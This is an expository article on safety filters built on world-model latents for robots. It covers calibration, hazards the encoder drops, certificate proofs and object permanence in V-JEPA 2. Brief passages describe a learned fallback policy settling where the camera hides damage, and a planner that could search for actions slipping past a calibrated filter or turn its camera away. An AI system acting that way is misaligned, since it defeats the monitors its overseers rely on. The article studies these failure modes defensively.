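The most reliable way to handle the wax would be to leave the infrared camera on the robot. But a company that sells thousands of robots may not want to put one on each, so Kim and colleagues tried using it only in training. Their third world model receives only colour images but has to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image from its latent. It can reduce the infrared error only by inferring the temperature from what it does receive, such as where the pan is and where it was before. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, 2025) had already used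 training-only information to make agents safer under partial observability.

| World model | Pan lifted, out of 20 trials | Infrared brightness when the filter took over (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 3 | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Colour and infrared | 20 | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
| Colour only, trained to reconstruct infrared as well | 20 | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

The third model lifted the pan every time, although its encoder captured about as little information about the current temperature as the ordinary colour model's (normalised mutual information of 0.15). It was better at predicting consequences. After predicting ahead without new images, it classified moments almost as well as the model with infrared input, with an F1 score of 0.943 against 0.986, where 1 is perfect classification. Reconstructing infrared images presumably trained it to predict that a pan on the plate gets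 hotter and a lifted pan does not, which is enough for choosing the right action.

The third model does not reliably choose the right moment to take over. The filter with infrared took over within a narrow range of temperatures close to the limit, while the third model took over earlier on average and much less consistently. In this kitchen, the result is some wax that doesn't get as warm as it could have. The consequences would probably be worse if somebody put a preheated pan on the plate, because a hot pan and a cold one look alike in the colour camera's images, and the robot would have no history from which to infer that this one was already hot.

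Experiments by another group support using the extra sensor's readings as a prediction target. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot finger pushing objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. They tried to read the stiffness from the latents of several world models and scored the results with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect reading and about 0 for always guessing the average.

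A model that received touch readings as input but did not have to predict them scored −0.01. A model that never received touch readings but had to predict them from images scored 0.43, and one that both received and predicted them scored 0.50. A separate network trained to estimate stiffness directly from the sensor data reached 0.78, so even the best world model left a good deal unused. On recordings from real robots, force likewise remained readable after training when the model both received and predicted it. So installing a sensor may achieve little unless training also gives the model a reason to keep what it measures. (Kim and colleagues' model with infrared input also had to reconstruct the infrared images.)

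In one experiment, Tan and colleagues used extra training targets to make mass easier to read from the latent, but the model's forecasts of what a push would do still depended on mass only about a quarter as strongly as they should have. So a fact can be present in the latent without affecting the predictions a planner relies on. Counting how often the filter lifts the pan is a better test in this respect, because it measures what the robot does.

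### Pouring from a bottle that may be empty

In the second experiment, the arm holds an opaque bottle that is either full of rice or empty. A diffusion policy, a network that produces movements by gradually removing noise from random ones, has learned to tilt the bottle. More than five grains of rice on the table count as a spill. Tilting the empty bottle does no harm, but a full bottle looks the same on camera. One world model receives only colour images, and the other also receives readings from touch sensors, which help show whether the bottle contains rice.

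The safety filter is the other kind, model-predictive shielding. The diffusion policy proposes a chunk of 16 actions, about one second of movement, and the filter checks it in eight predicted steps. If the chunk passes, the arm carries out the first half and the policy proposes another chunk. Otherwise, the fallback stops the arm. Here the fallback needs no learning, because holding the bottle still is safe, so safety depends on whether the filter predicts the spill.

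Kim and colleagues let the policy tilt a full bottle 50 times and compared the models' failure probabilities for the chunks that caused a spill. The colour-only model gave many of these chunks a lower failure probability than the model with touch did. It could represent spilled rice well enough, but often failed to predict the spill.

Some of this optimism would remain even in a perfect colour-only model. If the training data had contained four harmless tilts of an empty bottle for every spill, and the images were otherwise the same, 0.2 would be the correct spill probability for all five tilts. That probability would be of little use to a filter that has to stop the spill and permit the four harmless tilts.

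### Choosing the threshold from recorded spills

The second remedy lowers the threshold and leaves the world model unchanged. Kim and colleagues choose the threshold by conformal prediction, the statistical procedure that Agrawal and colleagues used for their photographs of things to avoid. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the procedure is attractive because it gives guarantees for a finite sample without assuming anything about how the model works or what distribution the data follow.

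The engineers first choose the share $\alpha$ of spill-causing chunks they are willing to let through, here 12 per cent. They then note the highest failure probability that the model predicted during each of the 50 recorded spills. The sixth-lowest of these values becomes the threshold $\epsilon$. The filter accepts a chunk only if its highest predicted failure probability is below $\epsilon$.

The sixth value works because of a simple argument about ranks. Suppose the next spill-causing chunk comes from the same process as the 50 recorded ones, so that all 51 are interchangeable (statisticians call this exchangeability). Its value is then equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the order. It slips past the filter only if it lands in one of the six lowest, and the chance of that is 6/51, or 11.8 per cent. In symbols,

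$$\Pr\big(\max_k p_{\text{fail}}(z_k) < \epsilon \;\big|\; \text{the chunk causes a spill}\big) \le \alpha$$

where $p_{\text{fail}}(z_k)$ is the failure probability for the $k$-th predicted latent. Nothing in the argument requires the probabilities to be right. A bad model simply gets a lower threshold. It came out at 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

The researchers then ran each calibrated filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one. For the empty bottle, they counted a pour when the arm tilted it by more than 23 degrees.

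| World model | Threshold | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: poured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

The spill rate of 14 per cent (7 spills in 50 trials) is close to the target, and chance could easily explain the difference. Both filters were equally safe by this measure, but the colour-only filter achieved this by stopping most pours, including the harmless ones. It allowed 14 per cent of pours from the full bottle and 18 per cent from the empty one, a difference too small to mean much. A score with no information about the rice would give roughly this result, because a threshold that stops 88 per cent of the harmful pours would also stop 88 per cent of the harmless ones. With touch, the filter allowed 60 per cent of the harmless pours, and its 95 per cent interval (45 to 73 per cent) does not overlap with that of the colour-only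 filter (9 to 32 per cent).

Whether 14 per cent is acceptable depends on what is in the bottle. The guarantee covers chunks that would cause a spill, so a robot that only handles full bottles would spill about one in seven of them. For rice that is a nuisance, but for boiling water the engineers would want a much smaller $\alpha$, which requires more recorded accidents. With 50 recordings, the lowest rate the procedure can guarantee is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. Guaranteeing 1 per cent requires at least 99 recorded spills. Recording that many is feasible with rice, less so with boiling water, and not feasible for harms that nobody is willing to cause on purpose, unless they can be simulated.

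A fixed threshold also depends on the robot's surroundings staying as they were during calibration. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) adjust the filter's caution while the robot is working. Their filter compares each predicted latent with the latent that the encoder computes once the next image arrives. The recent errors determine the size of a region around the next prediction, and the filter uses the worst safety value in that region. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery patch on which it moved one and a half times as fast as in training. The errors grew, and the filter steered the car away in time, whereas the car collided when it used the earlier filters tested for comparison.

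Prediction error can reveal that a car has moved too far because the car looks different from the prediction. It would probably not have helped with the colour-only wax filter. The model predicts an ordinary-looking pan and the camera shows one, so the error stays small while the wax overheats. With the opaque bottle, the error would first become large when the rice appeared.

### Controllers that hide nothing and planners that search

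The ordinary controllers in these experiments held a pan still or tilted a bottle without taking the filter's output into account, so hiding a harm gave them no advantage. The 85 per cent and 14 per cent therefore measure blind spots, not how often a robot would seek one out. The simulated vehicle comes closer to showing that behaviour, because its fallback policy learned to maximise a safety value computed from camera images and settled where the camera could not show the damage. The infrared version drove away, so the missing information is probably the reason. The cause is harder to establish on the real arm. The colour-only policy may have left the pan on the plate because lifting it would have exposed overheated wax, or because the model had learned something false about lifting.

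The conformal guarantee holds if the chunks that reach the filter resemble the recorded ones. That is a reasonable assumption for a diffusion policy that tilts the bottle in the same way whether or not there is a filter. But a planner of the kind LeCun proposes would compare many chunks and select those with a low predicted cost. If it considers ten chunks that would all cause a spill, and each has an independent 12 per cent chance of scoring below the threshold, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.88^{10}$, or 72 per cent. Real candidates would resemble one another, so the chance would be lower for ten, but a planner can easily try thousands.

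Statisticians have begun to study calibration when people or programs react to the calibrated model. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) seeks guarantees that still hold after such reactions. To keep the problem tractable, it assumes that the reactions may depend on how the model scores its inputs but not on the threshold. A planner that keeps generating chunks until one passes the filter violates this assumption, because the threshold determines when the planner stops.

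## An obstacle the encoder drops, and a proof about what a latent cannot certify

The colour camera recorded neither the heat of the wax nor the rice inside the bottle, so no encoder could have kept them. But an encoder can also lose a hazard that the images show clearly. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Johannes Mootz, Mani Amani and Reza Akhavian built a simulated maze in which the encoder loses a visible block.

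A planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze towards a goal. The ball's own sensors measure its position and velocity, and a camera records images of 64 by 64 pixels. In each episode, the program puts one block in one of seven free squares. Only the images show the block, so a filter can react to it only if the encoder keeps it. Each action is five pushes in a row. The filter checks one action at a time, and the ball brakes if the filter rejects the action. The team counted an action as a hazard if the ball touched the block or a wall during the pushes or while braking afterwards. In 3,000 recorded episodes of random actions, 16.8 per cent of the actions were hazards.

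The team kept the planner the same and gave the filter three different latents. The *planner latent* is the world model's own description of the scene, in 192 numbers. The team trained that model without safety labels, and the filter is a classifier on top of the latent. The *jointly trained latent* comes from the same kind of world model, trained to predict the safety label as well. The *safety latent* comes from a separate, smaller encoder that receives the same images and sensor readings but learns only from the safety labels. Sixteen of its 20 numbers describe the image, and the other four give the ball's position and velocity.

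### Six hundred pairs of scenes

To find out which latents contain the block, the team built pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block stands. For each pair, they kept the ball's position, its velocity and the action the same, and simulated the result with the block in two different squares. They kept the pair if the action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. They then drew 600 of the 1,794 remaining pairs at random.

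Any difference between the two latents of a pair must come from the block. The two planner latents of a pair were almost identical. The median distance between them was about a hundred-thousandth of the median distance between latents of scenes from different pairs. This ratio was about 1 per cent for the jointly trained latent and 88 per cent for the safety latent.

A filter distinguishes a pair if it rejects the action in the dangerous scene and accepts it in the safe one. The filter on the planner latent did this for none of the 600 pairs, the filter on the jointly trained latent for 10 per cent, and the filter on the safety latent for 86 per cent. The filter on the planner latent rejected the action in both scenes for 484 pairs and accepted it in both for the other 116. A better classifier on that latent would not have helped much, because its inputs for the two scenes would still have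 been almost identical.

It is less clear why the safety labels did so little for the jointly trained latent. Most hazards in the maze involve walls, and a network can infer those hazards from the ball's position, so keeping the block in the latent may have done little to improve label prediction. The team also trained this model only once, with a single weight on the labels, and a heavier weight might have worked better.

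A separate encoder has to learn from labels, which are usually scarcer than images, but it can start from a pretrained network. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025), failure classifiers built on pretrained networks generally did better than those that learned to process images from scratch.

### An average that hides the block

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian calibrated each filter by conformal prediction, as Kim and colleagues had done with the rice, and aimed to accept at most 2 per cent of hazards. By the same ranking argument, with 598 calibration hazards, a new hazard has an 11/599 (1.8 per cent) chance of being accepted. In the table, a block hazard is an action that would have been safe without the block.

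| Filter built on | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner latent | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Jointly trained latent | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Safety latent | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters meet the target, since 2.1 per cent is within the margin of error. But the planner-latent filter lets through more than one in seven of the hazards the block causes.

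Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 hazards involve the block, and about 15 of those get through. For the total to be 18, only about 3 of the other 900 can get through. The filter must therefore be nearly perfect at walls, which keeps the total low even though it misses about 15% of the hazards involving the block.

This becomes dangerous when the mix of hazards changes. If the same robot moved to a maze where half the hazards involved blocks, then at these rates, about 78 hazards in 1,000 would get through, almost four times the target. This would not contradict the guarantee, which assumes that new hazards resemble the recorded ones. But an engineer who knew only the overall figure of 1.8 per cent would have no warning of the increase.

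Engineers could calibrate on block hazards alone and get the 2 per cent guarantee for those too. The planner-latent filter would then have to reject almost any action that might hit a block in any of the squares, whether or not a block stood there. Somebody must also first recognise blocks as a separate kind of hazard.

### How much a latent forces a filter to refuse

When a latent does not distinguish a safe action from a hazard, a filter has to accept both or refuse both. The team measures how often this happens with the *overlap*. Two recorded images almost never produce exactly the same latent, so the team sorts similar latents into 100 groups and similar actions into 9, which makes 900 cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

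For example, suppose one cell holds 50 safe actions and no hazards, a second holds 30 safe actions and one hazard, and a third holds 20 safe actions and 15 hazards. Half of the safe actions are in cells with a hazard, so the overlap is 50 per cent. A filter that gives one verdict per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards must refuse the second and third cells, including their 50 safe actions. It can accept the first cell, so the minimum share of safe actions refused is exactly 50 per cent. The same count proves the general case, with any number of cells.

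The overlap was 96 to 97 per cent for the planner latent, 94 to 96 per cent for the jointly trained latent and 44 to 46 per cent for the safety latent. (The ranges come from three different ways of drawing the cells.)

These figures are a poor guide to how many safe actions a real filter refuses. A trained classifier can separate actions within a cell, which is why the planner-latent filter refused 30 per cent of safe actions and not 97. The cells were also large, averaging over 100 recorded actions each, and a single hazard in a cell is enough for every safe action there to count towards the overlap. With twice as many groups of latents, the safety latent's overlap fell to 37 per cent, and with one action per cell it would be zero for any latent. The overlap is therefore useful only for comparing latents at the same cell size. In that comparison, the safety latent had far lower overlap at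 all three sizes the team tried.

Refusals also depend on how easily a classifier can use the information it gets. The same small classifier refused 16.1 per cent of safe actions when given the safety latent, but 25.9 per cent when given the simulator's complete true state, which includes the block's position. So part of the safety latent's advantage probably comes from the form of its 20 numbers, not only from what they encode about the block.

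### What the filters cost the planner

The team then ran the planner with each filter for 150 episodes. In 109 of them, the goal was on the same side of the block as the ball. The middle columns of this table cover only those 109, and the last two cover all 150.

| Filter built on | Reached the goal | Ran out of time | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
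| True state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety latent | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The main effect of the missing block was that the planner ran out of time. With a filter on either of the world model's latents, the ball kept braking until it had used up its 60 allowed actions. It also rarely hit anything, partly because it moved so little. With a filter on the safety latent, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, but 7 per cent of episodes ended in a collision, compared with 4 per cent for the planner latent. With 150 episodes, the differences in collisions are too small to rank the filters by safety, but the difference in goals reached is large.

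In these runs, the planner could not have picked out collisions that the filter would overlook, because it searched for routes in the planner latent, which does not contain the block either. The team also calibrated the filters on random actions, and left extending the guarantee to actions that a planner proposes for future work.

### States that share a latent

In the maze, better training could have made the encoder keep information about the block. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) ask what any filter can still guarantee once the encoder has dropped information. They define a *fiber* as the set of all states that share one latent. For the planner latent, scenes that differ only in the block's position are on the same fiber, or have latents so close that the classifier treats them alike.

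Let $h(x)$ be the true safety of a state $x$, with $h(x) \ge 0$ meaning safe. A *certificate* is a function $\phi$ of the latent that never overstates true safety:

$$\phi(E(x)) \le h(x) \quad \text{for every state } x \text{ that the system can reach}$$

If the certificate is at least zero, the robot is safe. But $\phi$ assigns the same number to every state on a fiber, so that number cannot exceed the safety of the worst reachable state on the fiber.

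Their main example has two variables. In simplified form, it is

$$\dot x_1 = u, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2, \qquad z = x_1, \qquad h = 1 - x_1 - x_2$$

A dot means the rate of change per second, and $u$ is the controller's action. The encoder keeps $x_1$ and drops $x_2$, which grows at a rate proportional to its size. Suppose $x_1$ starts at 0 and the controller does nothing. Then the latent stays at 0.

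If $x_2$ starts at exactly 0, it stays there, and safety is 1 forever. If it starts at 0.01, it grows as $0.01e^t$, and safety is

$$h(t) = 1 - 0.01\,e^t$$

| Time in seconds | Latent | Hidden variable | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 4.6 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0 | 4.03 | −3.03 |

The safety value crosses zero after $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ seconds. A smaller disturbance only delays this. If $x_2$ starts at 0.0001, the system becomes unsafe after about 9.2 seconds.

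A certificate would need one number for the latent 0 that is no higher than true safety at any of these moments. Since true safety keeps falling without limit, no such number exists. This follows from three conditions that hold together:

1. The latent contains no trace of the hidden variable, now or later.
2. The hidden variable is unstable, so small differences in it grow.
3. True safety has no lower limit among the reachable states that share the latent.

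### Why no monitor after the encoder can help

In the example, the safe run and the unsafe run produce the same latents and actions at every moment. Any program that receives only latents and actions therefore gives the same output for both, however long its memory. This applies to a better classifier, a learned safety value and an alarm.

An alarm based on prediction errors would not go off either. The latent model "$z$ changes at the rate $u$" is exactly right, so its prediction error is zero while the system becomes unsafe. Cao and Bansal's filter gets more cautious as prediction errors grow, so it would not get more cautious here.

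Mootz and colleagues also show this with a simulated cart that balances a pole while rolling along a four-metre track. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity but drops the cart's position and speed. The pole starts with the same slight tilt in both runs. One cart starts at rest in the middle, and the other 1.5 metres to one side, moving at half a metre per second. The controller receives identical latents and applies identical forces, but the carts leave the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds.

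The proof requires that the latent contain no trace at all of the hidden variable, which is probably rare in a trained network. If $x_2$ leaks into the latent with a small strength $c$, so that $\dot z = u + c\,x_2$, a program can recover it:

$$x_2 = \frac{\dot z - u}{c}$$

But dividing by a small $c$ magnifies noise. If $c$ is 0.001, an error of 0.01 in the measured rate becomes an error of 10 in the hidden variable. The maze's planner latent is close to this case, because the block changes it, but so little that the classifier's score differed by at most 0.00016 between the two scenes of a pair.

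### Harms that have a worst case

Most harms that this kind of robot can do have a limit. A broken vase cannot become much more broken, so the condition that safety falls without limit does not hold. Mootz and colleagues show that a certificate can then exist even though the hidden variable is still invisible and unstable. They replace $x_2$ in the safety function by $\tanh(x_2)$, which rises with $x_2$ but never exceeds 1. If the hidden variable can cost at most half a point of safety,

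$$h = 1 - x_1 - 0.5\tanh(x_2) \;\ge\; 0.5 - x_1$$

so $0.5 - z$ is a certificate. A robot that keeps $z$ at or below 0.5 is safe whatever the hidden variable does.

A certificate can exist and still be useless. If the factor is 2 instead of 0.5, the best certificate is $-1 - z$. At $z = 0$ this equals −1, so it can't confirm that the robot is safe even when the hidden variable is 0. The same problem arises with the vase. Suppose a whole vase counts as 1 and a broken one as −1. If both states are reachable and share a latent, a certificate can be at most −1 there, and the filter has to treat every such situation as if the vase were broken. This is the rule of assuming the worst again, with the same drawback of refusing plans. So for ordinary household damage, the impossibility proof matters less than how often safe and unsafe states share a latent, which the overlap is meant to measure.

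### When a finite margin is enough

Engineers often certify safety with a *barrier function*, which is positive inside a safe region and which the controller can keep from falling below zero. The controller lets it fall only at a rate that shrinks as it approaches zero. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* that a barrier function computed on latents also protects the physical system, provided that it leaves a margin for errors in the latent model. Their proof certifies a latent only if no unsafe state maps to it. In the two-variable example, every latent has some unsafe state that maps to it, so the proof certifies none of them.

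Mootz and colleagues add a second margin for the differences within a fiber. They pick one reference state $x_z$ on each fiber and define the *fiber defect* as the furthest that true safety can fall below the reference:

$$D(z) = \sup_{x}\,\big[\,h(x_z) - h(x)\,\big]$$

where $x$ ranges over all reachable states with latent $z$. If the barrier function $\phi$ does not overstate safety at the reference states, and the controller enforces it on the latent model, then a system that starts within the permitted region satisfies

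$$h(x(t)) \;\ge\; \phi(z(t)) - D(z(t)) \;\ge\; -\Big(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + \bar D\Big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest error in the model's prediction of how the latent moves, $L$ is the steepest slope of $\phi$, $\alpha$ sets how fast $\phi$ may fall, and $\bar D$ is the largest defect on any reachable fiber. The right-hand side is negative, so this bound only limits how unsafe the system can get. To guarantee safety, engineers have to keep $\phi$ above the margin and check that the controller can enforce this stricter limit.

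The fiber defect is finite if the hidden variable settles down by itself. In another version of the example, the hidden variable follows

$$\dot x_2 = x_1 - a\,x_2$$

with $x_1$ fixed at 0.5, and each unit of it reduces safety by 0.5. It starts somewhere between −0.5 and 0.8 and moves towards $0.5/a$. The barrier function $1 - z$ equals 0.5 throughout.

| Rate $a$ at which the hidden variable settles | Upper limit of the hidden variable | Fiber defect | Lower bound on true safety |
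|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

As $a$ approaches zero, the defect grows without limit, while the barrier function stays at 0.5. Engineers cannot tell from the latent which row of the table applies, so they have to learn this from the physics or from tests with extra sensors. For a pan of wax that has left the hot plate, they can reasonably expect the hidden temperature to settle, because the pan cools.

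Mootz and colleagues analyze linear systems under some further conditions, such as that the visible part of the state stays bounded. They find that the margin is finite for every barrier function of this kind if true safety does not depend on any hidden direction that grows. If safety does depend on one, no continuous certificate exists. Engineers who know the system's equations can check which case applies before they train a controller.

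Mootz and colleagues have to estimate the margins for learned encoders. They trained 30 pairs of small encoders for the cart, and to one encoder in each pair they added a training term that made the cart's position easy to recover from the latent. The latent model's average error was slightly higher with the extra term (1.29 against 0.96), so an engineer judging by that error alone would have chosen the worse encoders, those without it. With the term, the median estimate of the fiber defect fell from 0.80 to 0.03. The estimated bound implied safety on some part of the track for 29 of the 30 encoders with the term, but for none of the 29 usable encoders without it.

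These encoders received the true physical state rather than images, and the estimates come from samples, so they are not guarantees. All but one of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track, so the difference is in what an engineer could promise beforehand about the cart's behavior.

### Looking as an action

In the proof, two states are indistinguishable if they lead to the same latents forever *under the controller's policy*, even if another policy would separate them. Mootz and colleagues point out that this is weaker than the usual definition, which requires that no series of actions could separate the states.

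For the linear systems in the theorem, the choice of actions does not matter, because two states that produce the same observations under one series of actions do so under every series. Turning a camera is not linear in this sense, because the action changes how the image depends on the rest of the world. A robot that keeps its camera on the wall cannot tell a whole vase from a broken one, but it can if it turns the camera back to the vase.

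An engineer who finds that a filter cannot detect a hazard should therefore also ask whether the robot could detect it by acting differently. The robot could look behind the box, lift the bottle to feel its weight, or nudge an object to see if it is loose. None of this would help with the block in the maze, because the camera already shows the block and the encoder drops it.

A planner that chooses its own policy can also choose one that turns the camera away, as the robot did on the short cut. A proof that a filter works under one policy does not cover this, because the planner may switch to another. The proof would have to cover every policy the planner can choose, or the designers would have to rule out those that turn the camera away.

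### Why training may drop what a controller needs

An encoder can drop an unstable variable even though small changes in it soon have large effects. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that a standard way of training such encoders does not prevent this. In their paper, an *unstable mode* is a direction in which small deviations grow unless a controller corrects them, such as the tilt of a balanced pole.

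A JEPA model learns to predict its own next latent. It could do this perfectly by giving every image the same latent, which would be useless. To prevent this collapse, developers add a term to the training objective to keep the latents spread out. Toso and colleagues use one called SIGReg, which pushes the latents towards a standard bell-shaped distribution.

One of their examples has an unstable part that grows by a factor of 1.25 per step and a stable part that shrinks by a factor of 0.85. The action $a_t$ affects both:

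$$x^{u}_{t+1} = 1.25\,x^{u}_t + a_t, \qquad x^{s}_{t+1} = 0.85\,x^{s}_t + 0.6\,a_t$$

Suppose the latent is a single number and the encoder keeps only the stable part, $x^s$. The next latent then depends only on the current latent and the action, so the model can predict it without error. If $x^s$ follows a bell curve in the data, a rescaled copy of it also satisfies SIGReg. The training objective is then at its minimum, but the latent contains nothing about the unstable part, which grows from 0.01 to more than 1 in 21 steps without correction. Toso and colleagues prove that no controller that acts only on such a latent can stabilise the system.

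The proof shows only that training *can* end this way. Training data make this outcome more likely, because people who record a robot usually keep it from falling over. In the recordings for this example, the initial spread along the unstable direction was a thirtieth of that along the stable one. Trained on these data with SIGReg, the model learned a badly misaligned unstable direction, and its controller failed to stabilise the system.

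Other groups have seen similar losses of information in models trained on images. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), a model trained with SIGReg encoded images of two balls, only one of which the agent controlled. Distances between its latents correlated at 0.40 with how far the uncontrolled ball had moved, but at about zero with how far the controlled ball had moved. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026), a robot pushed small objects, and researchers could recover neither the pusher nor the objects from the latent.

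### A remedy that keeps what actions can move

Toso and colleagues add another training task, which they call *endpoint inverse dynamics*. A second network must infer the actions an agent took during a short clip from the clip's first and last latents. If a series of actions moves the system in a direction that the encoder drops, the final latent is the same as if the agent had not taken those actions, so the network cannot recover them. Toso and colleagues prove that, for linear systems with sufficiently varied actions, an encoder that allows perfect recovery of the actions keeps every direction that actions can reach within the clip.

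One test used a simulated cart with a pole and a controller that computes its corrections from the model's behaviour near the upright position. The controller succeeded in none of ten trials with SIGReg alone and in all ten with the new task. A search-based planner moved a simulated walking robot forward by less than a metre on average without the new task and by about 9 metres with it.

The cart result is weaker evidence for a lost mode than it seems. A planner that searches many action sequences and replans at every step also succeeded in all ten trials with SIGReg alone, so that model must have kept enough information to balance the pole, even though its local predictions were too poor for the other controller. The models also received the measured positions and speeds of the cart and pole, so they did not depend on images alone.

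The remedy also cannot restore information that a frozen encoder has already dropped. When Toso and colleagues put a small trainable network on top of the frozen vision model DINOv2, the controller used near the upright position failed in every version they tried. The same limit would apply to V-JEPA 2-AC, whose encoder is also frozen.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian already used this remedy in the maze. They trained their planner latent with next-latent prediction and endpoint inverse dynamics, and it still lost the block, probably because no action moves the block. The proof covers only directions that actions can reach, and the position of a fixed block is not one of them. The block does affect the ball when the two touch, so training put some pressure on the encoder to keep the block, but apparently too little.

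Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, found the same selectivity and count it as an advantage. They trained encoders on pictures of moving dots to recover the action from each pair of successive latents. The number of directions in which the latents varied matched the number of ways the agent could move the dots. When they added a dot that moved at random, the latents ignored it. Discarding this information saves capacity if the moving object is a distraction, but a safety cost needs it if the object is a child running across the room.

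One way around this is to keep both kinds of information but store them separately. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) divides the latent into a part that actions influence and a part that they do not, and its planner uses only the first. When the picture contained several distracting shapes, this planner reached its goals more often than planners that used the whole latent. Byrd and colleagues concede that the method could not handle things that interfere directly with the task, such as something blocking the view. A safety readout could use both parts while the planner still ignores the distractions, though they did not test this. Even then, nothing in the training would ensure that the second part keeps information about a small, motionless block.

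## A hidden ball: what world models keep of an object out of view

A planner computes its costs on predicted latents, so the predictor, as well as the encoder, must keep the vase in its latents. If the predictor loses the vase when the camera turns away, the lowest-cost plan is again to take the short cut with the camera turned away. Whether the predictor loses the vase depends a great deal on what it learned to match in training.

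### What the predictor learns to match

V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of V-JEPA 2 that plans for a robot arm, learns to predict the latent of the next camera image. While the camera shows a bare wall, this target is the same whether the vase is whole or broken. A prediction that also encoded the breakage would be further from the target, so training favors predicted latents that omit it. The network could still get this information from the latents of earlier frames, but a readout that receives only the predicted latent can't.

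World models of the Dreamer family, on which Cao and Bansal build their safety filter, carry a latent $z$ from step to step instead, as the models in the wax experiment did:

$$\hat z_t \sim f(\cdot \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{E}(\cdot \mid \hat z_t, o_t)$$

The network $f$ predicts the next latent $\hat z_t$ from the previous latent and action, and the encoder $\mathcal{E}$ corrects this prediction with the new image $o_t$ to produce $z_t$. If the image shows a wall instead of the vase, any information about the vase in $\hat z_t$ can still pass into $z_t$. The latent only has to let another network reconstruct the image, so it can also hold information about things the image does not show.

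If the camera turns back to the vase later in a training clip, a model whose latent no longer encodes the vase makes a larger prediction error, and training adjusts the earlier latents to reduce it. Training does not teach the model in this way to retain facts that no later image reveals, such as the glass that fell behind the shelf. Clip length also limits what the model learns to retain. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model of the Dreamer 4 type, which uses a window of frames instead of carrying one latent forward. Their window held 24 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video, so training never reinforced retaining a vase that had been out of view for longer.

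### A ball that drops out of the prediction

Psychologists call the expectation that hidden things continue to exist *object permanence*. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured how much object permanence V-JEPA 2 has. They tested the predictor from its pretraining, which fills in missing parts of video clips, not the one used to plan for the robot arm.

They rendered clips of a ball moving along a straight line in front of a tiled background. Each scene has two versions that are identical up to a certain moment. After that, the ball continues in one version and has vanished in the other. From that moment on, Xie and Alanwar withheld the strip along the ball's path from the encoder, and the predictor had to fill it in from the rest of the clip. They also encoded both complete versions, which gave them two reference latents for the strip. A scene counts as "ball present"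 if the prediction $\hat z$ is closer to the version with the ball:

$$\lVert \hat z - z_{\text{present}} \rVert_1 < \lVert \hat z - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1$$

Random guessing would give "present" in half the scenes, but a predictor with no memory would do so in far fewer, because it would fill the strip with background, which resembles the version without a ball. Xie and Alanwar measured this lower baseline with a control in which the ball never appeared. They repeated the comparison for each 0.27 seconds of video in 60 scenes, using three sizes of V-JEPA 2, from ViT-L (the smallest) to ViT-g (the largest).

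| Share of scenes read as "ball present" | At once | After 0.27 s | After 0.53 s | After 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball, ViT-L | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Moving ball, ViT-H | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Moving ball, ViT-g | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| No ball (control for the moving ball), ViT-H | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Stationary ball, ViT-H | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
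| Stationary ball, ViT-g | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The drop was largest in ViT-H, where the share fell from 0.92 to 0.00 within 0.27 seconds, and the largest model did hardly better. V-JEPA 2 kept more of a ball that had stopped before the strip went missing. From 0.53 seconds on, ViT-H kept the ball in 41 per cent of scenes on average, ViT-L in 16 per cent and ViT-g in 13 per cent, compared with at most 7 per cent for the controls. Copying the last visible latents into the strip gives 97 to 98 per cent, so the predictor keeps less of a motionless ball than copying does.

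It did worst with containers. In these scenes, an opaque box closed over the ball, moved and later opened. ViT-H predicted a ball in the opened box in 5 per cent of scenes after half a second and in none after two seconds. When the box stayed still, the share never exceeded 17 per cent.

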